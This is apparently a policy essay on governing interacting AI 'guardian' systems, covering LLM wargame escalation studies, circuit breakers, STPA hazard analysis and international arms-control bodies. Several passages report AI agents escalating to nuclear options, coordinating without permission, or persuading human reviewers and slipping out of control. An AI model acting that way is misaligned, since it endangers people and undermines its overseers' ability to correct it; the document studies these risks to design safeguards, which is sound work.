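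Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games produce data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They also suspect that the models learned from strategic writing that covers threats much more than backing down. Both objections matter for predicting human wars, but they matter less here because guardians may well be language models trained on the same writing. A bigger weakness is that the models in these games played rival governments that wanted to win. The games therefore show that models can respond to force with more force, but not that two systems with different protective jobs would do so.

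In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions, with no opponent. They used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

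For guardians, the inconsistency may be more troubling than the averages. An inspector who tests once how the responder reacts to an alarm from the monitor learns only what the responder did that time. To estimate how strongly it responds in general (the 0.4 in the model above), the inspector would have to repeat the test many times with different wordings.

### Slowing the guardians down

The simplest remedy for the silent data centre is for the responder to send the monitor a list of the sites it has disconnected, which would explain why they went silent. But a developer could infect its own computers in order to be disconnected and then train in private, so the monitor would still need another way to check, such as the site's electricity use or a visit from an inspector.

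Developers can also have each system consider de-escalation before it acts. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 study with one small model, Mistral 7B, and instructed it to write a short private note about ways to de-escalate before each action. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%. Tension still rose over the simulated fortnight, and each result is based on ten runs. But halving the response can make a large difference. If each of the four systems in the alert model responded with a strength of 0.2 instead of 0.4, they would settle at 2.5.

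A longer pause is riskier here than it was in the stock market, because malware keeps spreading while the responder waits, whereas nobody loses money on new trades while trading is stopped. If the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes, it grows by about 0.6% during a five-second pause and about 41% during a five-minute pause. It would be safer to let the responder disconnect the first site at once and make it wait before disconnecting others.

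Rate limits work in a similar way. Suppose the four systems update every second but can raise their alert by only one level an hour. They then take nine hours instead of six seconds to reach level 10. They still get there if nobody intervenes, so the limit only gives people time to investigate. An opponent could also use decoys to exhaust the responses the limit allows before starting the real attack.

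Human confirmation is the most popular safeguard. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The usual example of its value is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He had evidence that did not come from the system he was checking. A duty officer who sees only the guardians' own alerts has much less to go on, and in an escalation those alerts will appear to confirm one another. Rivera and colleagues warned that people who come to rely on AI advice may carry it out with little thought, which would leave the AI effectively in charge.

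### Who holds the brake?

All these measures act on one guardian at a time. The New York Stock Exchange also had its own brake on trading in 2010, but orders went elsewhere. Afterwards the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, worked with the exchanges on a common rule. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the rule required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

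The equivalent for guardians would be a brake that stops all of them together. It would have to receive alerts from every guardian and be able to override each one. Its operator would also have to decide whether a burst of alarms was an escalation or a real series of attacks, which is a harder and broader judgement than any single guardian makes. The brake would therefore be a coordination layer with authority over the whole arrangement, even if its builders consider it a safety feature. Unlike the agents that coordinated without permission, it would have this authority by design.

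The brake can only stop a guardian, but the effect of stopping one depends on what happens by default. When the brake stops the biosecurity screener, DNA suppliers either ship every order unchecked or ship nothing. When it stops the responder, the disconnected data centres either come back online or stay cut off. Whoever chooses these defaults decides who bears the risk during a pause. Someone trying to get a dangerous order past the screener might only need to trigger the brake at the right moment, by bribing its operator or provoking the guardians into a false escalation.

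The Chicago pause avoided much of this because nobody had discretion over it. It had a fixed trigger, lasted five seconds and ended automatically. A brake for guardians could copy these features. For example, once the responder had disconnected 20 sites in an hour, the brake could block new disconnections for ten minutes, while leaving the existing ones in place and letting the screener keep working. Somebody would still have to set the numbers, and could later change them. The reach of such a brake can also grow. In 2010 the pause affected a single futures contract. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a later version that automatically pauses trading in the linked options whenever it pauses a futures contract. That is sensible because the prices depend on each other. If guardians react to one another, their brake's operators would have the same reason to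 extend it.

In the alert model, if one of the four systems ignores the others and stays at level 1, the other three settle at level 7 instead of rising indefinitely. This suggests that designers could prevent runaway escalation by making some guardians ignore others' alarms, although they would then miss some threats that only combined signals would reveal. With this arrangement, nobody would need the power to stop every guardian in an emergency. Someone would still have to know how strongly each system responds to all the others, and be able to refuse when an operator wants to connect another. A national regulator could not refuse a system that belongs to another government.

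## Why can the whole fail when every part does its job?

A regulator that can refuse connections between guardians would still need to know which ones are dangerous. Inspecting each system alone would not be enough, because runaway feedback can start between systems even when they all follow their rules. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a way to look for such dangers before they cause an accident.

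### Accidents without a broken part

In older methods of safety analysis, engineers mostly look for parts that can fail. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts one by one and ask what would happen if each failed. Both methods suit a machine made of valves and switches. But software doesn't wear out, and it can cause an accident by doing exactly what its designers specified, in a situation they had not foreseen.

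Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can measure how reliable a valve is, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. In STAMP, accidents happen when no person or mechanism keeps the system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

The theory describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses each command using a process model, its picture of the process's current state. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. Even a conscientious duty officer will not pass on the next alert if they think the threat responder has already dealt with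 an attack.

The method of analysis that goes with the theory is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. List the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, and a collision is a loss.
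2. Draw the control structure, the map of who commands whom and what feedback returns.
3. For every command, look for unsafe control actions. There are four types: the controller does not give a command that safety requires; it gives one that creates a hazard; it gives one too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or continues too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and what would prevent it.

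### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was on its way to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Two separate systems were meant to prevent a collision. A controller in Zurich could tell either crew to change height. Each plane also carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

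The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
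| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

A copilot on the Tupolev twice pointed out the instruction to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The inquiry found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned in either plane. It concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Either safeguard would therefore probably have prevented the collision on its own.

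The crew had no effective rule for whether to obey TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev operator's regulations banned manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left pilots free to use their own judgement. The designers of TCAS had foreseen that a crew might do the opposite of an instruction, and the device could reverse its instructions, but only under certain conditions. One was that the planes were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two planes were descending together and never met these conditions.

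Überlingen is an imperfect example of the whole failing while every part does its job, because much had gone wrong in Zurich. Maintenance work had removed a visual collision warning from the controller's screens, and he did not know it was missing. The main telephone system was switched off and the backup was faulty, so a colleague in Karlsruhe who saw the danger two minutes before the collision could not get through. A second controller was resting, which managers had allowed on quiet nights for years.

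But the last chance to avoid the collision was lost because the controller had a wrong picture of the situation, which is the kind of failure Leveson's theory emphasises. The controller thought the Tupolev's descent had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft, without knowing that the Boeing was descending too. TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground, and the Boeing's crew reported their instruction to descend by radio only 23 seconds after receiving it.

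Three months later the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. That is now the international rule, and it resolves the conflict without merging or connecting the two systems.

### A hazard analysis of the three guardians

An analysis of the compute monitor, the biosecurity screener and the threat responder might start with three losses: mass deaths from a catastrophe, serious harm caused by the guardians themselves, and a guardian gaining authority that nobody granted it. Any outcome that people find unacceptable can count as a loss, so the third can be listed alongside deaths. If the analysts leave it out, they will treat every new power that prevents a death as having no downside.

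The corresponding hazards are that no guardian acts on an ongoing threat, that an essential service is cut off when there is no attack, and that a guardian holds records or powers outside its mandate.

At the top of the control structure, a legislature sets the three mandates and receives reports. Below it, three agencies each set the thresholds for one guardian and read its logs. The screener controls DNA suppliers by holding orders, and the responder controls networks by disconnecting sites. The monitor can only raise an alarm. The duty officer passes alerts from all three guardians to the responder's operators. Commands go down and feedback goes up three separate chains, which join only at the legislature. The systems they control are also connected, because DNA suppliers and data centres both use networks that the responder can disconnect.

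The table gives one unsafe action of each type.

| Type | Unsafe action | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The screener fails to hold a dangerous order, because its list of sequences is in a data centre that the responder has disconnected | The responder must not disconnect a site the screener depends on unless a backup is running |
| Command creates a hazard | The responder disconnects a laboratory that is designing a vaccine, after mistaking a large data transfer for theft | The responder must consult the screener's agency before it disconnects a laboratory working on an outbreak |
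| Wrong time or order | The monitor's alarm alerts a developer to a suspicious training run while the responder is still tracing the intruders behind it, and they escape with a copy of the model | The monitor must delay such an alarm until the responder is ready |
| Wrong duration | The screener goes on holding an order after its staff have cleared the customer | A hold must expire after three days unless somebody renews it |

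Of the four constraints, one agency could arrange only the expiry of holds by itself, because each of the others concerns a link between two guardians. Delaying the alarm also creates a hazard, since a dangerous training run may finish while the monitor waits. The monitor's agency will want a short delay and the responder's agency a long one, and in this structure only the legislature can choose between them.

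Different examples might have given a different split, but counting the cases analysts would have to check gives a similar result. Suppose three guardians each have one command and are either acting or idle. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and the other two guardians can be in four combinations of states, which makes 48 cases. Both of the others are idle in only 12 of these, and the remaining 36 depend on what at least one other guardian is doing. With ten guardians there would be 20,480 cases, and a team that studied each guardian alone would cover only 40 of them. Most of the cases are probably harmless, but analysts would still have to check them to find the ones that aren't.

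### Who can impose the constraints?

The agencies could try to settle conflicts between each pair of guardians separately. They might agree that the monitor overrides the screener, the screener overrides the responder, and the responder overrides the monitor. Each agreement may be sensible, but if all three guardians call for different actions at the same laboratory, each has to give way to another. Priorities among three guardians can be set pair by pair in eight ways, two of which are circular. With four guardians, 40 of the 64 possible arrangements contain a circle.

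One body therefore needs enough authority over all the guardians to write compatible rules for them. It would also have to see every agency's reports of accidents and near misses, and review any change that affects a link. It would not have to run the guardians or read their records about individuals. ICAO, for example, decides whether pilots should obey TCAS or a controller, but it doesn't fly aircraft or direct traffic.

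Even a rule about priority moves authority from one system to another. TCAS now takes priority over controllers, but only on whether to climb or descend, and only until the planes are clear of each other. A rule that the responder's disconnections always prevail would be much broader. During an epidemic, it could let the responder decide in practice which laboratories keep working, a biosecurity decision its mandate doesn't cover. Like the TCAS rule, a safer rule would cover only one kind of action and end automatically.

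Designers can sometimes remove the hazard instead. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, notes that STAMP treats such a redesign as the best kind of safety measure, though the paper leaves open how well the approach will carry over to AI. If the screener kept a copy of its list at each DNA supplier, the responder could disconnect any data centre without stopping the screening. Nobody would then need the power to enforce a rule about backups. The mistake about the vaccine laboratory is harder to design away, because the responder lacks information that the screener's agency has.

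### What the method has found in AI systems

Applications of STPA to advanced AI are recent and mostly small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined an imagined AI company whose internal research uses an agent the company does not fully trust. The loss to be prevented was theft of the company's secrets. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for this situation.

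Mylius identified several weaknesses that the sketch had left unstated. Security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down if research managers objected. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. The company might have no way to confirm that resetting the agent's memory had worked. The first two involve no broken component, so a search for faulty parts could easily miss them. But the sketch was never meant to be complete, the analysis followed only one of 18 hazards, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same weaknesses.

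Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give an example closer to a guardian in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They compiled a table of ways that human controllers can lose control of an AI system, for instance because the system processes information much faster than they do. They then tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agents watch chat messages for bomb threats, and many of the entries applied. However, their framework covers people controlling a single AI system. It leaves out collusion between AI agents, harm from interactions between separate systems, and arrangements with no single controller, which are the main things an analyst of divided guardians would need it to cover.

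*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmless abilities can combine to cause harm. Its example is an office agent that can read a calendar, move events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as it should, but tells a colleague that the treatment is the reason.

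The researchers used STPA to derive requirements, such as leaving private reasons out of emails, and turned them into precise rules. In their design, separate software checks each action against the rules before the agent can carry it out. They tested a formal model of this design with a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The guardians' constraints could work similarly, but the software relies on labels marking which information is private and which sources are trustworthy. Three agencies would have to agree on the labels or let a central body assign them.

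With thousands of cases to examine, that body would probably use AI for some of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool of this kind. The hazards it identifies include a false system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out before anyone resolves its errors. Someone who wanted to give the responder more power could exploit either hazard without tampering with the guardians.

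### Does it find more than other methods?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA, using 21 students. STPA was more effective but took longer. Students analysing software for a class exercise are a weak guide to what experienced engineers would miss in a national security system.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is the best-known professional evaluation of the method. Experts from the FAA, NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian aviation regulators learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. They found real flaws that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked. The organisers checked the findings against problems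 that had appeared in service and that neither group had known about. This is a better test than asking participants for their opinions, which make up much of the report. For example, most participants believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

Mylius reports that in a trial of STPA at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But John Thomas, who led the FAA evaluation, co-wrote the account of the Google trial and the STPA handbook, so the strongest professional evidence comes largely from one of the method's developers. The FAA evaluation did not cover a full certification project, and its participants were not speaking for their agencies.

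*Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that applied STPA to an important information system for several years. The team was talented and experienced, but the project was not producing what its sponsors expected. According to Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, guidance for aircraft makers describes STPA as a "supplemental lens" to use alongside the standard methods.

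This evidence justifies using STPA on guardians, especially on the links between them, but it doesn't justify removing a limit on a guardian just because an analysis found no hazard in doing so.

### When the analysis misses something

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee to find every route to an accident. That is a good reason to keep each guardian's authority small, whatever rules govern the links. Such a limit reduces the damage even from an accident that no constraint prevents because nobody foresaw it. If the screener can only delay a parcel for three days, a false alarm, a stolen password or a bad rule from the central body can't make it do anything worse to a customer.

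Narrow systems are also easier to analyse. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a single task partly because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one. But components with limited powers can still do great harm together. TCAS could only recommend a climb or a descent, and the controller could only speak to the crews.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to limit the links between parts as well as the parts themselves. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that operators do not expect and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, with little slack for stopping the sequence. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts the rest. A dam is tightly coupled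 but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought such systems would inevitably have serious accidents, however careful their operators were. Extra safety devices might not help, because each one adds new interactions.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Matthijs Maas's argument that even narrow AI applications are prone to accidents of this kind because they are complex, opaque and fast. The remedies it lists include limiting how far AI is built into important functions and restricting its autonomy and speed.

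Suppose each of the three guardians wrongly shuts something down once a year. If each mistake sets off the other two guardians, society has to cope with three triple shutdowns a year instead of three single ones, even though no guardian has become less reliable. A hospital that can manage for a day without its network may not manage if its DNA supplier and cloud computing also stop that day.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central command because operators have no time to consult one another, but complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. He concluded that an organisation cannot do both well, but guardians need both. A central body can decide in advance whether a disconnection overrides a request to wait, but it may know less than the screener's staff about the laboratory at the other end of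 the connection.

Leveson and colleagues have argued that Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Engineers can often couple the DNA-order screener loosely, with few automatic links to the other guardians, because a parcel can usually wait three days while two agencies talk by phone. Malware can spread through a network before people have time to talk, so the responder's designers have much less choice.

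## Would separate international institutions keep the guardians apart?

Designers could also make the guardians more independent of one another by giving each one to a different international body. A new AI agency might run the compute monitor, and a health or disarmament organisation might run the biosecurity screener. Each body would have its own founding treaty. Nearly every government would have a say in each guardian without owning any of them, whereas under the American and Chinese pair of watchmen, each government owns a system outright.

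### What the existing bodies may do

Governments have already created separate bodies for different types of the most dangerous weapons, and these bodies differ greatly in strength. Under the 1957 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors may enter any place at any time, see any data and approach anyone whose job involves the relevant material, but only in countries that receive material or help through the agency. Most inspections rest on narrower agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and inspectors normally go where a government has declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a hidden Iraqi programme, member states negotiated an additional protocol that opens more sites, though it still gives much less access than the statute's wording suggests. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept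 inspections. A compute agency with the same exemption could not require inspections in the United States or China.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger power on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to clarify the matter, and can call for a special session of all the members if its doubts remain after 60 days. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in the other country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if three-quarters of its 41 members agree. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, instead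 of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

Even a challenge inspection is slow by the standards of software. The suspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, a total of five days. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime, which is useful at a chemical plant, where evidence has to be driven out, but a trained AI model can be sent out over a network. If the screener could hold a suspicious parcel for only three days, the hold could expire before inspectors entered the laboratory that had ordered it.

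The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Two of the Council's 15 members voted for an investigation, three against, and ten abstained. Anyone who wanted the convention to run the screener would first have to build an organisation to do it.

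The World Health Organization (WHO) receives and checks reports of outbreaks, but it needs a government's consent to send a team. The pandemic agreement that its members adopted in May 2025 denies the WHO secretariat any authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. The United States, a large market for synthetic DNA, had given notice four months earlier that it was leaving the WHO.

No international body can disconnect a data centre. The closest thing to a threat responder's mandate is Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council call on members to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" with a country that threatens the peace.

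| Body | What it can examine | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Declared nuclear material, and more under the additional protocol | Withdraw help, report to the Security Council |
| OPCW | Declared plants, and any site after a challenge | Suspend a member's rights, refer grave cases to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Members can complain to the Security Council |
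| WHO | Reports of outbreaks | Issue recommendations |
| Security Council | Whatever it orders others to inspect | Impose sanctions, authorise force |

Responsibility for inspecting the weapons is divided, but serious violations of all three treaties end up before the same 15 governments.

### Seeds, ozone and forum shopping

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). One sample of maize, for example, could fall under three agreements. A 1983 UN agreement treated crop varieties as the common heritage of mankind, a 1992 biodiversity treaty gave each country sovereign rights over its own plants, and a 1994 trade agreement required members to protect new varieties as intellectual property.

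Raustiala and Victor found that governments engaged in forum shopping, taking their case to whichever body was most likely to favour them, and that legal disputes were concentrated at the boundaries between agreements. Negotiators often used vague wording to deal with contradictions and left others to resolve them in practice.

An AI model that designs pathogens could raise the same problem for the guardians as the maize. The AI agency might claim it because it came out of a large training run, and the biological body might claim it because it designs pathogens. A government that wanted to avoid inspection would argue for the body with weaker powers, while one worried about a rival's model would take the case to the stronger body. After a few such cases, the AI agency would employ biologists and handle biological cases without any amendment to its treaty.

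Robert Keohane and Victor were more hopeful in a 2011 article on climate policy. They placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive regime and a set of unconnected agreements, and argued that governments tend to end up with them when their interests differ and nobody is sure which policy will work. Loosely linked bodies can each fit their rules to their own subject, and one can keep changing while another is stuck. Keohane and Victor also proposed tests for telling good regime complexes from bad ones, including whether the rules are compatible and whether the bodies are accountable.

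The treaty that protects the ozone layer has since borne them out. Manufacturers replaced the chemicals it banned with hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no damage to ozone but warm the planet strongly. In 2016 the treaty's members amended it to phase those down too. They used an ozone treaty against climate change because it already had experts, a fund and rules that governments obeyed. Most people who care about the climate were rightly pleased, but this was still mandate expansion, and it happened because the ozone body worked well while the body responsible for climate change was moving slowly.

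### One AI agency or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied this kind of history to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central body would have more political weight, leave less room for forum shopping, and be easier for poor countries to take part in, since they cannot send delegates to a dozen meetings. But it would take years to set up and might then be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. It would also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, since each new member is another government that may want the rules weaker. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

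They were writing about AI policy in general, and one of their arguments for a single institution becomes an argument against it when applied to guardians. Political weight helps an organisation stand up to large companies, but the division was supposed to prevent an organisation that runs a surveillance system from having that weight.

Later proposals mostly divide the work differently. Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023) sketched four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to do safety research. Because these bodies are divided by type of work rather than by threat, a single organisation would still do all the monitoring. The leaders of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that something like the IAEA might eventually have to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing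 power. They added that it should keep to existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. This would limit its mandate, though "existential risk" includes biological and computer attacks as well as the AI itself.

Separate treaties offer one protection that a domestic agency lacks, because they are extremely hard to amend. A substantive change to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs the support of a majority of members with no member voting against, so one objector among more than 190 can stop it. If each guardian had a founding text like that, formal expansion would be close to impossible, but the record in Syria suggests that governments expand mandates by other means instead.

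### Two bodies and one culprit

Arms-control agreements often separate finding facts from drawing conclusions. For example, the seismic network that monitors for nuclear tests sends its data to member governments, which judge for themselves whether a nuclear explosion caused a tremor. Similarly, the fact-finding mission that the OPCW sent to Syria in 2014 was allowed to establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them.

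In August 2015 the Security Council voted to fill the gap by creating a Joint Investigative Mechanism. The OPCW had the chemists, samples and interviews, and the UN supplied a mandate to name the people responsible. Neither had been assigning blame on its own, but by late 2017 the mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for four attacks, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April, and the Islamic State group for two.

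Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate three times in October and November 2017, and the mechanism closed. Russian diplomats called its work unprofessional, partly because the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which was a real weakness. An expiry date is one of the best protections against a guardian that outgrows its purpose, but its value depends on who can block renewal, which in this case included an ally of the accused government.

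In June 2018, after the joint body had ended, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's authority. A single vote against would have defeated an amendment to the convention, but the majority treated the change as a decision under the existing text, which needed only two-thirds of the votes cast. The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks. That July, according to HSToday, the Executive Council expressed deep concern that Syria had not cooperated with the investigators or given them access, and demanded that it do both. The following spring, members suspended Syria's right to vote.

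The OPCW's separation between establishing facts and assigning blame had therefore lasted about four years. Its end is hard to regret much, given what the investigators found. But the same sequence could serve a worse cause just as well. One body's restriction leaves a gap, a joint project fills it, the project closes, and one of the partners keeps the power. If the compute agency and the biological body ever set up a joint team, its mandate should specify what happens to the team's powers and records afterwards.

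### The same governments in every room

Delegates to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the World Health Organization mostly report to the same foreign ministries. This weakens the separation between the guardians even when the organisations have no contact with each other. If the three bodies decided independently whether to share their guardians' data, each with an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all three would agree is one in eight. It rises to one in two if the same governments vote the same way in each body.

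Membership and voting rules vary between institutions, so a government that dominates one guardian's board might be outvoted on another's. Russia, for example, has a veto in the Security Council but none at the OPCW, where it lost its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election.

Iraq is the closest precedent for dividing guardians by function. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave Iraq's nuclear programme to the IAEA and its chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a new commission, UNSCOM. The same resolution let UNSCOM choose undeclared sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit, so UNSCOM partly directed the IAEA's work. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's mandate had not changed, but governments lent it its experts and much of its technology,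 which made it easy for a member state to use its access for other purposes. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose staff worked for the UN. An international guardian would face the same problem if its chips, model and engineers all came from one country.

The Security Council has authority over all these bodies and can change what they do without amending their treaties. The additional protocol on nuclear inspections is voluntary, but Council resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to ratify it, cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation and stop enriching uranium (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Iran ignored most of these requirements. In 2013 the Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site in Syria without going through the challenge inspection procedure.

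The Council can also impose duties on every country at once. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed a resolution obliging all states to freeze terrorists' funds and warn one another of plots. Under the Charter, members' duties to the UN override their other treaties, so a similar resolution might override a confidentiality clause in the screener's founding text. A resolution to connect the guardians would need nine of the 15 members in favour and none of the five permanent members against, and it would probably get those votes in the weeks after an engineered epidemic.

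The veto is the only serious check on the Council's power to turn all three guardians on a country together, and it protects the wrong countries. It would protect the United States and China, where most of the world's advanced AI is under development, but not a small state. Separate institutions under the Council could therefore end up divided in dealing with the strongest governments and united in dealing with everyone else.

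### What governments were proposing in late 2026

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced several new arrangements for AI, but none puts anyone in charge of a guardian. The most concrete came from President Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes two agreements on AI: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet describes the same two agreements but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

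Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added some detail in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, but that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

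In the three-guardian world, this would be the duty officer's telephone without the alerts. Each government would report on itself when it chose to, and neither would gain a right to inspect the other. The line would therefore have little authority, but it could still be valuable if two countries' automated defences began reacting to each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. A larger role looks unlikely for now. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

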